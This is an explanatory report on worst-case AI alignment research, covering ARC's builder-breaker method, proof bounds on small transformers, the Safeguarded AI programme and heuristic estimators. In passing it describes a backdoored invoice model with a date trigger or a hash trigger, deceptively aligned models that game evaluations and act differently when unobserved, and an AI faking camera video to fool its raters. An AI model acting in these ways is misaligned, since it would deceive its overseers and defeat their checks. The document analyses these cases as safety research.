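# Heuristic Arguments and Worst-Case Guarantees in AI Alignment Theory

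## What worst-case alignment theory tries to do

In worst-case alignment theory, a branch of AI safety research, researchers look for training methods that would yield a trustworthy AI system even if training produced the least convenient model consistent with the data. They start by looking for ways a method could fail, and they abandon the method, at least in its current form, once they find a plausible one. Most other AI safety researchers start from existing models and look for what makes them behave better.

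The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021, runs the largest programme of this kind. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that allows for the chance that nothing goes wrong.

### Networks, training and intent alignment

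A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. A modern model has trillions of weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, and nobody chooses them by hand. Developers choose a loss, which measures how bad an output is, and a training distribution, which supplies the examples. Training then searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(x, f_\theta(x))]$ small, where $f_\theta$ is the network with those weights, $D$ is the training distribution and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes the loss on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and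 repeats.

Very different weights can reach the same low average. The average also excludes inputs that $D$ never supplies, so the network's behaviour on those inputs is a by-product of the search. Researchers call this carry-over to new inputs "generalisation", and most disagreements in alignment are about how networks will generalise.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) counts an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This is usually called intent alignment. The definition concerns A's motives, not its competence. If A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Knowing more about H would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. The definition also excludes the question of which actions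 are right, and precautions such as locking an AI system in a secure box, which cope with bad motives instead of preventing them.

Christiano admits this is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a program, and equating a system's motives with its training objective seems wrong, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness but few people try to maximise it. He finds "what H wants" even more troublesome. The Alignment Research Center describes the goal more simply as training models to be helpful and honest, and the danger as a powerful model that tries to manipulate and deceive people.

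### Why good test results are not enough

Suppose a company trains a network to approve or reject invoices, and every invoice in its training data is dated before 2028. Model A approves an invoice if and only if it matches a purchase order. Model B does the same until it receives an invoice dated 2028 or later, and from then on it also approves anything payable to one particular bank account. The two models give the same output on every training input, so their losses are equal and give no reason to prefer A. Their outputs would also match on any test set from the same period, however large.

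A suspicious tester could catch B by forging an invoice from 2028, but only because the trigger is easy to guess. B could instead switch its behavior when it sees a string whose cryptographic hash equals some fixed value. Anyone can compute such a hash, but as far as anyone knows, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to a string that produces it. Then a tester who has all of B's weights and knows about the switch still cannot produce an input that triggers it, although whoever picked the string can. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* gives this obstacle as a reason why searching for bad inputs can be hopeless.

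Training is very unlikely to produce a hash-based switch by accident. The worry is deceptive alignment, also known as scheming, which is a more natural route to the same pattern. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects someone to check it, and would behave differently when nobody does. It needs no hard-wired date, because it reasons about its training objective, looks for clues that training is over, and changes its behavior when it finds them.

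Selection may even favour models like this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes a hypothetical system that simply wants to be deployed as widely as possible. It would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, and he says that AI systems are already fully aware when they are being evaluated. If gradient descent nudged a clever enough model towards such a goal, the good scores would reinforce the change, and further training might make the model smarter without correcting the goal. Penalties for visible misbehaviour have a related weakness, since a model can respond by trying harder to avoid the penalty.

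People therefore judge the same models quite differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for an audience inside the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* states flatly that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. Part of this disagreement is probably about what "aligned" means. But even if people agreed completely about today's models, they still wouldn't know what a more capable model with equally good test scores would do.

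### What "worst-case" ranges over

A worst-case claim holds for every member of some set. In alignment theory, that set can be any of at least three things, which are easy to confuse because authors often don't say which one they mean.

One kind of worst-case claim is that a fixed network's output $f_\theta(x)$ is acceptable for every possible input $x$, including inputs that nobody would ever type. Another is that an alignment method works for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$, the set of weights that a training run could plausibly end with, including those of deceptive models. A third is that an agent avoids disaster in every environment from some broad class, even though it does not fully know the world it acts in.

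None of these implies the others. A proof that covers every input of one network does not cover the next network the same company trains. A method that works for every model may still allow failures on a small share of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan of this kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, describes training a model until an estimate of its catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. A guarantee for every environment applies to an agent only if the agent runs the algorithm in the theorem, which a trained network may not do. In this report, "worst-case" on its own means that a claim holds for every model that training might plausibly produce.

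The word "plausibly" limits the claim to models whose training was observed, which excludes a file of weights from an unknown source. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no observer with feasible computing power learns anything from the code beyond the program's inputs and outputs. If an adversary could scramble a network's weights like this, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer, in the same account, is to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

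An average-case guarantee is weaker, since it covers only typical weights from some random draw. One of the results ARC values most, an algorithm for estimating a network's mean output, has this kind of guarantee. Much of the remaining work is to extend such results from random networks to trained ones.

### Few empirical assumptions

Worst-case alignment theorists want methods that rest on few empirical assumptions, and they especially want to avoid betting on how networks happen to generalise. *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, a notice for early 2022, describes the aim as strategies that would keep working however far developers scale up machine learning and however the models work internally. Where success would depend on an unknown fact about advanced systems, ARC assumes the answer is unfavourable and does not extrapolate from present systems.

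Many other researchers do make the bet. They adjust the training data or the rewards, study how each change affects the resulting model, and keep the changes that help. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls this promising but thinks the projects' outcomes are highly correlated. Training-gaming, in which a model pursues whatever behaviour training is likely to reward, might emerge in all very capable models regardless of the set-up, and then every project of this type would fail together. He wants ARC's methods to work even in that case. Those methods also rest on large assumptions, namely that network behaviour has explanations and that a computer can find them, but these are claims about computation in general and do not depend on one training run turning out well by luck.

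*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for assuming the worst that people often conflate. If a misaligned model already exists and is looking for gaps in its overseers' defences, closing only some of them achieves little, so the overseers have to assume the worst. But gradient descent is not an adversary, so the chance that it produces a misaligned model depends on how common such models are among those it might find, not merely on whether they exist. If half of those models are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is one half.

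That is a real objection to treating the worst model in $\Theta$ as a forecast. The same essay has a better defence, which is to treat it as a working assumption, as cryptographers do. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed an eavesdropper on every message. They did not think this was usually true, but a scheme that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening, and not necessarily the other way round. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often radically easier to think about than realistic cases, because there is much less to specify. Both are good points as long as the pessimistic version of the problem has a solution. If it has none, the theorist may have made a solvable problem impossible. Nobody currently knows whether ARC's version has a solution.

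### Propose, refute, repair

ARC calls its method "builder-breaker". The builder proposes a training algorithm. The breaker then looks for a plausible story in which the algorithm leads to misalignment, or in which its extra cost over ordinary training, called the alignment tax, is so high that developers would not use it. One story is enough, and it doesn't have to be likely as long as it is consistent with everything known about the world. The builder then repairs the algorithm or adds an explicit assumption that rules the story out, and the process repeats.

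Suppose a system predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, then picks the plan whose predicted video human raters like best. In the breaker's story, the system understands the world better than the raters do, and finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and makes them show fake video. The fake video can look better than any real outcome, so the system picks that plan. A natural repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would miss. The breaker then supposes that the system's knowledge of off-camera events came from an enormous search during training, which no team of assistants can redo piece by piece, so the tampering stays hidden. The raters still need a way to make the system report what it already knows, a problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge.

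A breaker's story can also fail if it describes something impossible. For example, a breaker might imagine a model that predicts what its cameras will show by simulating every atom in the scene. But the computer that runs the model is part of the scene, and it cannot simulate itself in that detail. The breaker has to drop this story but can keep a milder one, in which the model uses concepts foreign to humans.

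The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says the method is fast because researchers can rule out most algorithms on paper without implementing them. It also says the method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. This limitation could be serious. For example, if ordinary training with some modest change to the data nearly always produced honest models, a method built on that regularity might be inexpensive and effective. A breaker would still reject it within minutes, because it is easy to describe a network without the regularity. The verdicts also depend on what counts as "plausible", which has no agreed definition, so two careful researchers may disagree about whether a proposal has been ruled out. ARC runs experiments, but mostly to generate and probe theoretical ideas.

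Christiano accepts this drawback partly because of timing. In *Returning to ARC* he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects that people will have months or years to find a replacement, probably not decades, and that human attention will be scarce. He also doubts that people would learn much from watching the old methods fail. He thinks the main difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that tries to take over a government is how smart they are.

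### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026. On 27 April 2021 he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for research on intent alignment (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). When ARC was recruiting for early 2022, its only research staff were Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC also incubated ARC Evals, which became the separate organisation METR (METR, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*.

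In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a narrower goal. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe this goal in *Competing with sampling* as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output, and they credit most of that year's progress to the change. In 2026 Christiano returned as executive director, with Jacob Hilton as vice-president of research. Christiano estimated that ARC had roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

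### Four routes to a guarantee

This report covers ARC's approach and three others. Researchers using formal proof show mathematically that a network or program meets a written specification on every input the specification allows. ARC considers proof too strict to be feasible for neural networks and instead works on heuristic explanations, which are mathematically explicit but unproved accounts of how a network's weights produce its behaviour. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, under rules that should make honesty the winning strategy. Cautious agents consider many hypotheses about their environment and hold back or ask for help when an action would be dangerous under any hypothesis they haven't ruled out.

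## Formal proof: what can be proved about a network and about the world

A formal proof is a chain of steps that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust the person or program that found it. Some researchers try to prove that a particular network computes the right outputs. Others want to prove that an AI system will not cause a specified harm, which requires a mathematical description of the world as well as the system.

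### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

A typical theorem about a network $M$ has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ is its correct answer, $D$ is the distribution that supplies both, and $f$ is a score. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the network's accuracy and $b$ is a lower bound on it.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved bounds of this form for very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, read a sequence of items and use a step called attention to set how much each item contributes to the output. The ones in this study had a single attention step and little else, and their task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.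 The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each proof combines a program $C$, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running $C$ on one network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

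The most obvious $C$ runs the network on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about $2^{47}$ operations, and every extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64. At the other extreme, the claim that the network is at least 0% accurate needs no computation. Finding a useful proof between these extremes requires knowing how the network works.

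Gross and colleagues got that knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a network's weights into an algorithm people can understand. They found that the network copies what it attends to, and that its attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one and hardly depends on the number's position. A 50 therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 49, although three 49s together get nearly as much as a single 50.

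Their "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For any sequence, consider the simpler sequences that keep its largest and last numbers and fill the other places using at most one further number from the original. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. So $C$ only has to check combinations of three numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

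Shorter proofs avoid the loop over three numbers by treating parts of the calculation separately and assuming the worst about each, even where the worst cases could not occur together. Some also replace the table of attention scores with an approximation that has a single direction, roughly "how large is this number", and assume the worst about what this leaves out. Proofs with this approximation reached 67.5% on average, compared with 70.2% for the sub-cubic proof in the table below, which does not use it.

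| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The averaging trick in the last row shows how a proof can lose accuracy and recover it. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but has only enough compute to vary two variables at a time. The simplest method is to minimise $f$ and $g$ separately and add the results. Now let $y$ run from 0 to 10, with $f = y$ and $g = -y$ plus a tiny amount that depends on $z$. The true minimum is about 0, but the simple method gives about $-10$, because it uses $y = 0$ in $f$ and $y = 10$ in $g$, which can't both hold at once. The trick averages $g$ over $z$ and moves this average into the $f$ term,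 so that the two large effects of $y$ cancel before the proof takes any minimum.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

The "unexplained dimensions" in the table are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour after granting the proof's assumptions. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of them. Gross and colleagues also compared different networks under the same proof strategy and found tighter bounds for networks whose attention table was closer to having one direction, although the relationship was moderate ($R^2 = 0.41$ in the clearest case). A vague or mistaken account of the mechanism therefore leads to a loose bound or a long proof. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general method for grading explanations of networks.

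The approach had trouble with small errors, even in a network with one layer. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and approximating the whole product by one direction introduces little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They could avoid this only by multiplying the matrices out, which is the work a short proof is supposed to save. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

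Another gap matters more for alignment. A proved accuracy of 95.3% still allows failure on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and those could be any inputs. Failures caused by a rare trigger like the one in the invoice example would easily fit within that number. Ruling out such a trigger this way would require a bound extremely close to 100%, and bounds that tight take much more computation to prove.

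Later work has mostly proved narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) applies to a pre-trained language model, TinyLlama. It attaches a certificate to its account of each block of the network, and a theorem written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, combines the blocks. But the error bounds used in the theorem are measured on a set of prompts, so the result depends on the assumption that other prompts behave similarly. A method by Hadad and colleagues, summarised in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), searches for a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole throughout a continuous region of inputs.

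*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes changing networks so that a solver can check claims about them, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program throughout a stated domain. It explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention patterns for all inputs near a given one. It reaches four layers on a synthetic transformer, and the network in its pruning demonstration has 1,218 parameters. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, as of August 2026, work on proving accuracy bounds and work on proving circuit properties both still use small models.

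### Proofs about outcomes

Even a perfect proof about a network's outputs would not establish that those outputs are safe to act on. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving statements about consequences instead. They share the worry that tests miss failures, and note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. Deployment can also change the conditions that the tests assumed. For example, once other drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them.

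Their proposal has three components. The first is a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything that matters for safety. It has to cover all relevant future effects, and where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. It also has to represent uncertainty for which nobody can justify a probability, for example by using a set of models instead of a single one.

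A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The authors would like it to reflect risk criteria that society has set through collective deliberation. A rule such as "never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Definitions of both have been proposed, but the authors admit that neither concept is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a distribution over them.

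The verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. One form of the resulting guarantee is

$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{the system violates } S) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every world model } W \text{ in the set } \mathcal{W},$$

where $S$ is the specification and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk. At its strongest the evidence is a formal proof that covers all inputs. The definition also admits a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, and even an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. "Guaranteed" therefore covers evidence of quite different strengths.

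For example, a water tank overflows at 10 metres, so its specification requires the level to stay below 10. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 1 metre per minute, a sensor reports it correctly every minute, and the valve closes within a minute of a command. The controller closes the valve at the first reading of 7 or more. The previous reading was below 7, so the level is now below 8, and it is below 9 by the time the valve has closed. This proof holds for every pattern of water use. If the valve jams, the tank can flood even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumes that the valve closes. If the water is contaminated, people may get sick even though the controller has met its specification. If a neural network replaces the simple rule, someone has to prove that the network closes the valve at every reading of 7 or more.

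### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and which Dalrymple originally directed. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. As of April 2025, nine teams were to work on quantitative guarantees for AI in applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

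ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the phase that would have funded a dedicated team to train AI for the workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every recent frontier model had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive without the programme's help. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have succeeded. Ammann, who has taken over as director, reports in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from this phase to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and will end in late 2027.

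The new applications are in cybersecurity. The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists eight projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, but the existing projects will run to completion.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals, restricts the claim to "pure cyber" attacks, in which an attacker can only send bits through wires to code running on hardware. This is a sensible place to look for early successes, because such a world is bounded and people can in principle describe it completely. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood determined attackers in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.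 But the restriction leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for only 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

The programme's goals for formal proof have changed too. A proof that a firewall follows its specification protects people from attackers, including AI systems, but it doesn't show whether the AI that wrote the firewall is trying to do what its operators want. Ammann's open questions include how well alignment methods will keep working and whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

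### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that we lack the world model such proofs would need. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification deduces results from fully specified rules, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very difficult to get models and data about the starting conditions that are accurate enough for strong guarantees. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same complaint about proposals that would need a model of human biology. He says these would require something like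 a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one proponent replied to Dickson that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems so that verification is possible. The reply addresses a common objection based on the halting problem, the theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it ever stops. Another commenter, who strongly favours shipping code with a proof of its properties, still called the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

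The design reply is convincing for software and for the water tank, but much weaker for an AI system that gives medical advice or designs molecules, because the hard part there is the patient or the molecule, which no engineer designed. Dalrymple and colleagues would account for unknowns by adding possibilities to the world model. This has little downside for a tank, but a model of human biology that included everything nobody can rule out would probably include a disaster after almost any action, so the verifier could approve hardly anything.

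Proponents largely agree with their critics that specifications can also omit harms. The call for proposals states that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may miss real attacks, and that the trusted parts of the system may rest on false assumptions. ARIA's remedy is to hire a separate team to attack each verified system in eight-week cycles. This has the usual limits of testing, but it targets a much smaller set of assumptions than testing the whole system would. Ammann expects people to put their effort into auditing specifications as proofs become easier to produce.

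Recent progress has most weakened the objection that formal proof takes too much labor. By ARIA's figures, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. Off-the-shelf language models can now write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification, and they succeed on 82% of benchmark tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% in Lean. A small program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. The proponent who answered Dickson had expected a surge in verification once AI could prove theorems at PhD level, which he anticipated by 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that before AI can verify an application, someone must still write down how it should behave. Better provers help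 much more with the verifier than with the world model or the specification.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. The NP-completeness result probably matters less than it seems, because engineers routinely solve large instances of such problems and can choose designs that avoid the hard ones.

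Competition may be harder to overcome. The FAR.AI speaker broadly favours using AI to build verified tools, but he denies that this is a substitute for work on AI safety and considers it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. ARIA's change of plan is some evidence for his view. ARIA originally argued for a gatekeeper on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now says that progress has shown this assumption to be false.

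### Why ARC gave up on proof

ARC wants to verify the trained network itself, so it cannot ask for a design that is easier to verify. The proof has to deal with whatever weights training produces. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the work by Gross and colleagues, concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

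A proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must use its worst-case value. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. If they all have the same sign, they add up to a total of size 100. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1 in size, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show that the signs are unrelated.

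Proving that something has no structure is hard. The digits of $\pi$ look random, and about a tenth of the known ones are 0, but nobody has proved that this proportion holds in the long run. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. This seems to be true, but nobody has proved it either. Treating the digits or the steps as random unless someone finds a pattern gives mathematicians good informal reasons to believe both statements.

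Researchers who study networks already reason like this. In an image-recognition network, they may find a neuron that responds to curves and feeds a later curve-detecting neuron, and conclude that the first helps cause the second's response. To prove this, they would have to rule out another neuron that cancels the effect. In practice, they assume there isn't one until someone finds one. ARC wants its heuristic explanations to make this kind of reasoning precise. It wrote one for the maximum-finding transformer by following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were. Unlike a bound, such an estimate can be wrong, and anyone who finds a cancelling neuron has to revise it.

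## Heuristic arguments: estimating without proof

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for exact rules for the kind of informal reasoning that mathematicians apply to the digits of $\pi$, as logicians once did for proof. The presumption in the title is the default guess

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

which holds only until someone shows how $X$ and $Y$ are related. Every other step in such an argument is ordinary deduction.

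### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent events, both happen with probability roughly $1/\ln^2 N$, so there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs up to $N$. This number grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

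But the two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if $x$ is prime then $x+2$ is odd as well, and this doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 has the opposite effect. If the events were independent, 3 would divide neither number with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. In fact $x$ and $x+2$ always leave different remainders, so two of the three possible remainders of $x$ spoil the pair. The true probability is $1/3$, which is $3/4$ of the independent figure. The same calculation gives a factor of $15/16$ for division by 5 and $35/36$ for division by 7. Over all primes the product is

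$$2 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \tfrac{35}{36} \times \cdots \approx 1.32.$$

The corrected estimate is very accurate. With the density $1/\ln x$ at each $x$, the naive product gives about 334,000 pairs up to 100 million and the corrected one gives 440,368, compared with an actual count of 440,312.

Some of the uncertainty in such an estimate is just chance. The naive method gives an expected count of about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, so finding none, or three, would not be surprising. Overlooking a connection between the numbers can cause a much larger error. For example, the only primes of the form $x$ and $x+1$ are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The same reasoning overlooks this and predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1, which makes no allowance for a missed connection.

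New arguments can also raise or lower an estimate. Fermat's last theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. For $n = 4$, Christiano and colleagues first treat fourth powers as if they were scattered at random, which gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying any solution by a whole number gives another solution, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers also bunch together at the low end of the relevant range, which raises the estimate to 1.7%, and accounting for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. There are no solutions, so the last two arguments moved the estimate the wrong way even though both were valid.

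For $n = 3$, the method at first wrongly predicts that solutions almost certainly exist. The estimated probability drops to 0 only after some far from obvious algebra shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one.

### What an estimator takes in and gives out

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that would carry out this kind of reasoning. It takes a formal expression $Y$ and a set of formal arguments $\Pi = \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m\}$, and outputs $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$, a best guess at the value of $Y$ given those arguments.

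Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Without any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so each contributes 4.5 and the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. An argument $\pi_{101}$ proving that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 changes the estimate to $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. An argument that only narrows a digit down to 5, 6, 7 or 8 changes that digit's contribution from 4.5 to 6.5.

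The most similar familiar program to a heuristic estimator is a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. Until it receives a valid proof, a checker gives no information about whether the statement is true, whereas an estimator always returns a number. One valid proof also settles a question permanently, but a heuristic argument never does, so an estimator has to accept several arguments and combine them. Neither program searches for arguments itself, and an estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments the estimator is given.

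The quantity $Y$ is a fixed number, even though the notation looks like a conditional expectation from probability theory. For example, the sixth decimal digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, with no randomness involved. The uncertainty comes entirely from calculations that nobody has done yet. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to every provable statement, whether or not anyone has found the proof. An estimator should return 4 for the constant 4, but it need not return 4 for $2 \cdot 2$ until it is given an argument that includes the multiplication.

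Under this definition, even random sampling counts as a heuristic estimator. ARC wants something narrower, which Christiano and colleagues call a deductive estimator. Suppose $Y$ is a sum of $2^{256}$ terms, and someone calculates 1,000 of them at random and finds that each equals 7. Sampling then suggests that the rest are probably 7 too. A deductive estimator updates its estimates for those 1,000 terms but not for the others, because the calculations gave no reason why the others should be 7. Sampling is more useful for this sum, but it doesn't explain why the terms are 7, and it would give the same answer if someone had rewritten the formula in an equivalent but unrecognizable form.

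### Mean propagation through a small circuit

A Boolean circuit computes with bits, which are either 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random.

Mean propagation is about the simplest possible method. It gives every input bit a probability of $1/2$ of being 1, then works through the gates in order, treating the two inputs of each gate as independent. The following circuit reproduces the numbers of an example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. It has input bits $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and computes

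- $d = z_1 \text{ XOR } z_3$, with estimated probability $1/2$
- $u = z_1 \text{ OR } z_2$ and $v = z_2 \text{ OR } z_3$, with $3/4$ each
- $A = u \text{ AND } d$ and $B = v \text{ AND } d$, with $3/8$ each
- the output, $A \text{ XOR } B$.

If $A$ and $B$ were independent, exactly one of them would be 1 with probability $\tfrac38 \cdot \tfrac58 + \tfrac58 \cdot \tfrac38 = 30/64$, or about 0.47. The circuit outputs 1 on two of its eight possible inputs, so the true probability is 0.25. The estimates for $A$ and $B$ are correct. The error comes from reusing $d$, which makes $A$ and $B$ tend to agree.

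The output is 1 with probability $P(A) + P(B) - 2P(A \text{ and } B)$, so an argument can improve the estimate by giving a better value for $P(A \text{ and } B)$.

| Connections pointed out so far | $P(A \text{ and } B)$ | Estimate for the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9/64$ | 0.469 |
| $A$ and $B$ both use $d$ | $9/32$ | 0.188 |
| $u$ and $v$ also both use $z_2$ | $5/16$ | 0.125 |
| If $z_2 = 0$, then $u = v = 1$ forces $d = 0$ | $1/4$ | 0.250 |

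The observation about $z_2$ is true and relevant, but it moves the estimate further from the right answer. It raises the estimated chance that $u$ and $v$ are both 1, partly by counting the case $z_1 = z_3 = 1$. In that case, $d$ is 0 and neither $A$ nor $B$ can be 1. The last argument removes that case.

### Fitting a simple model to each layer

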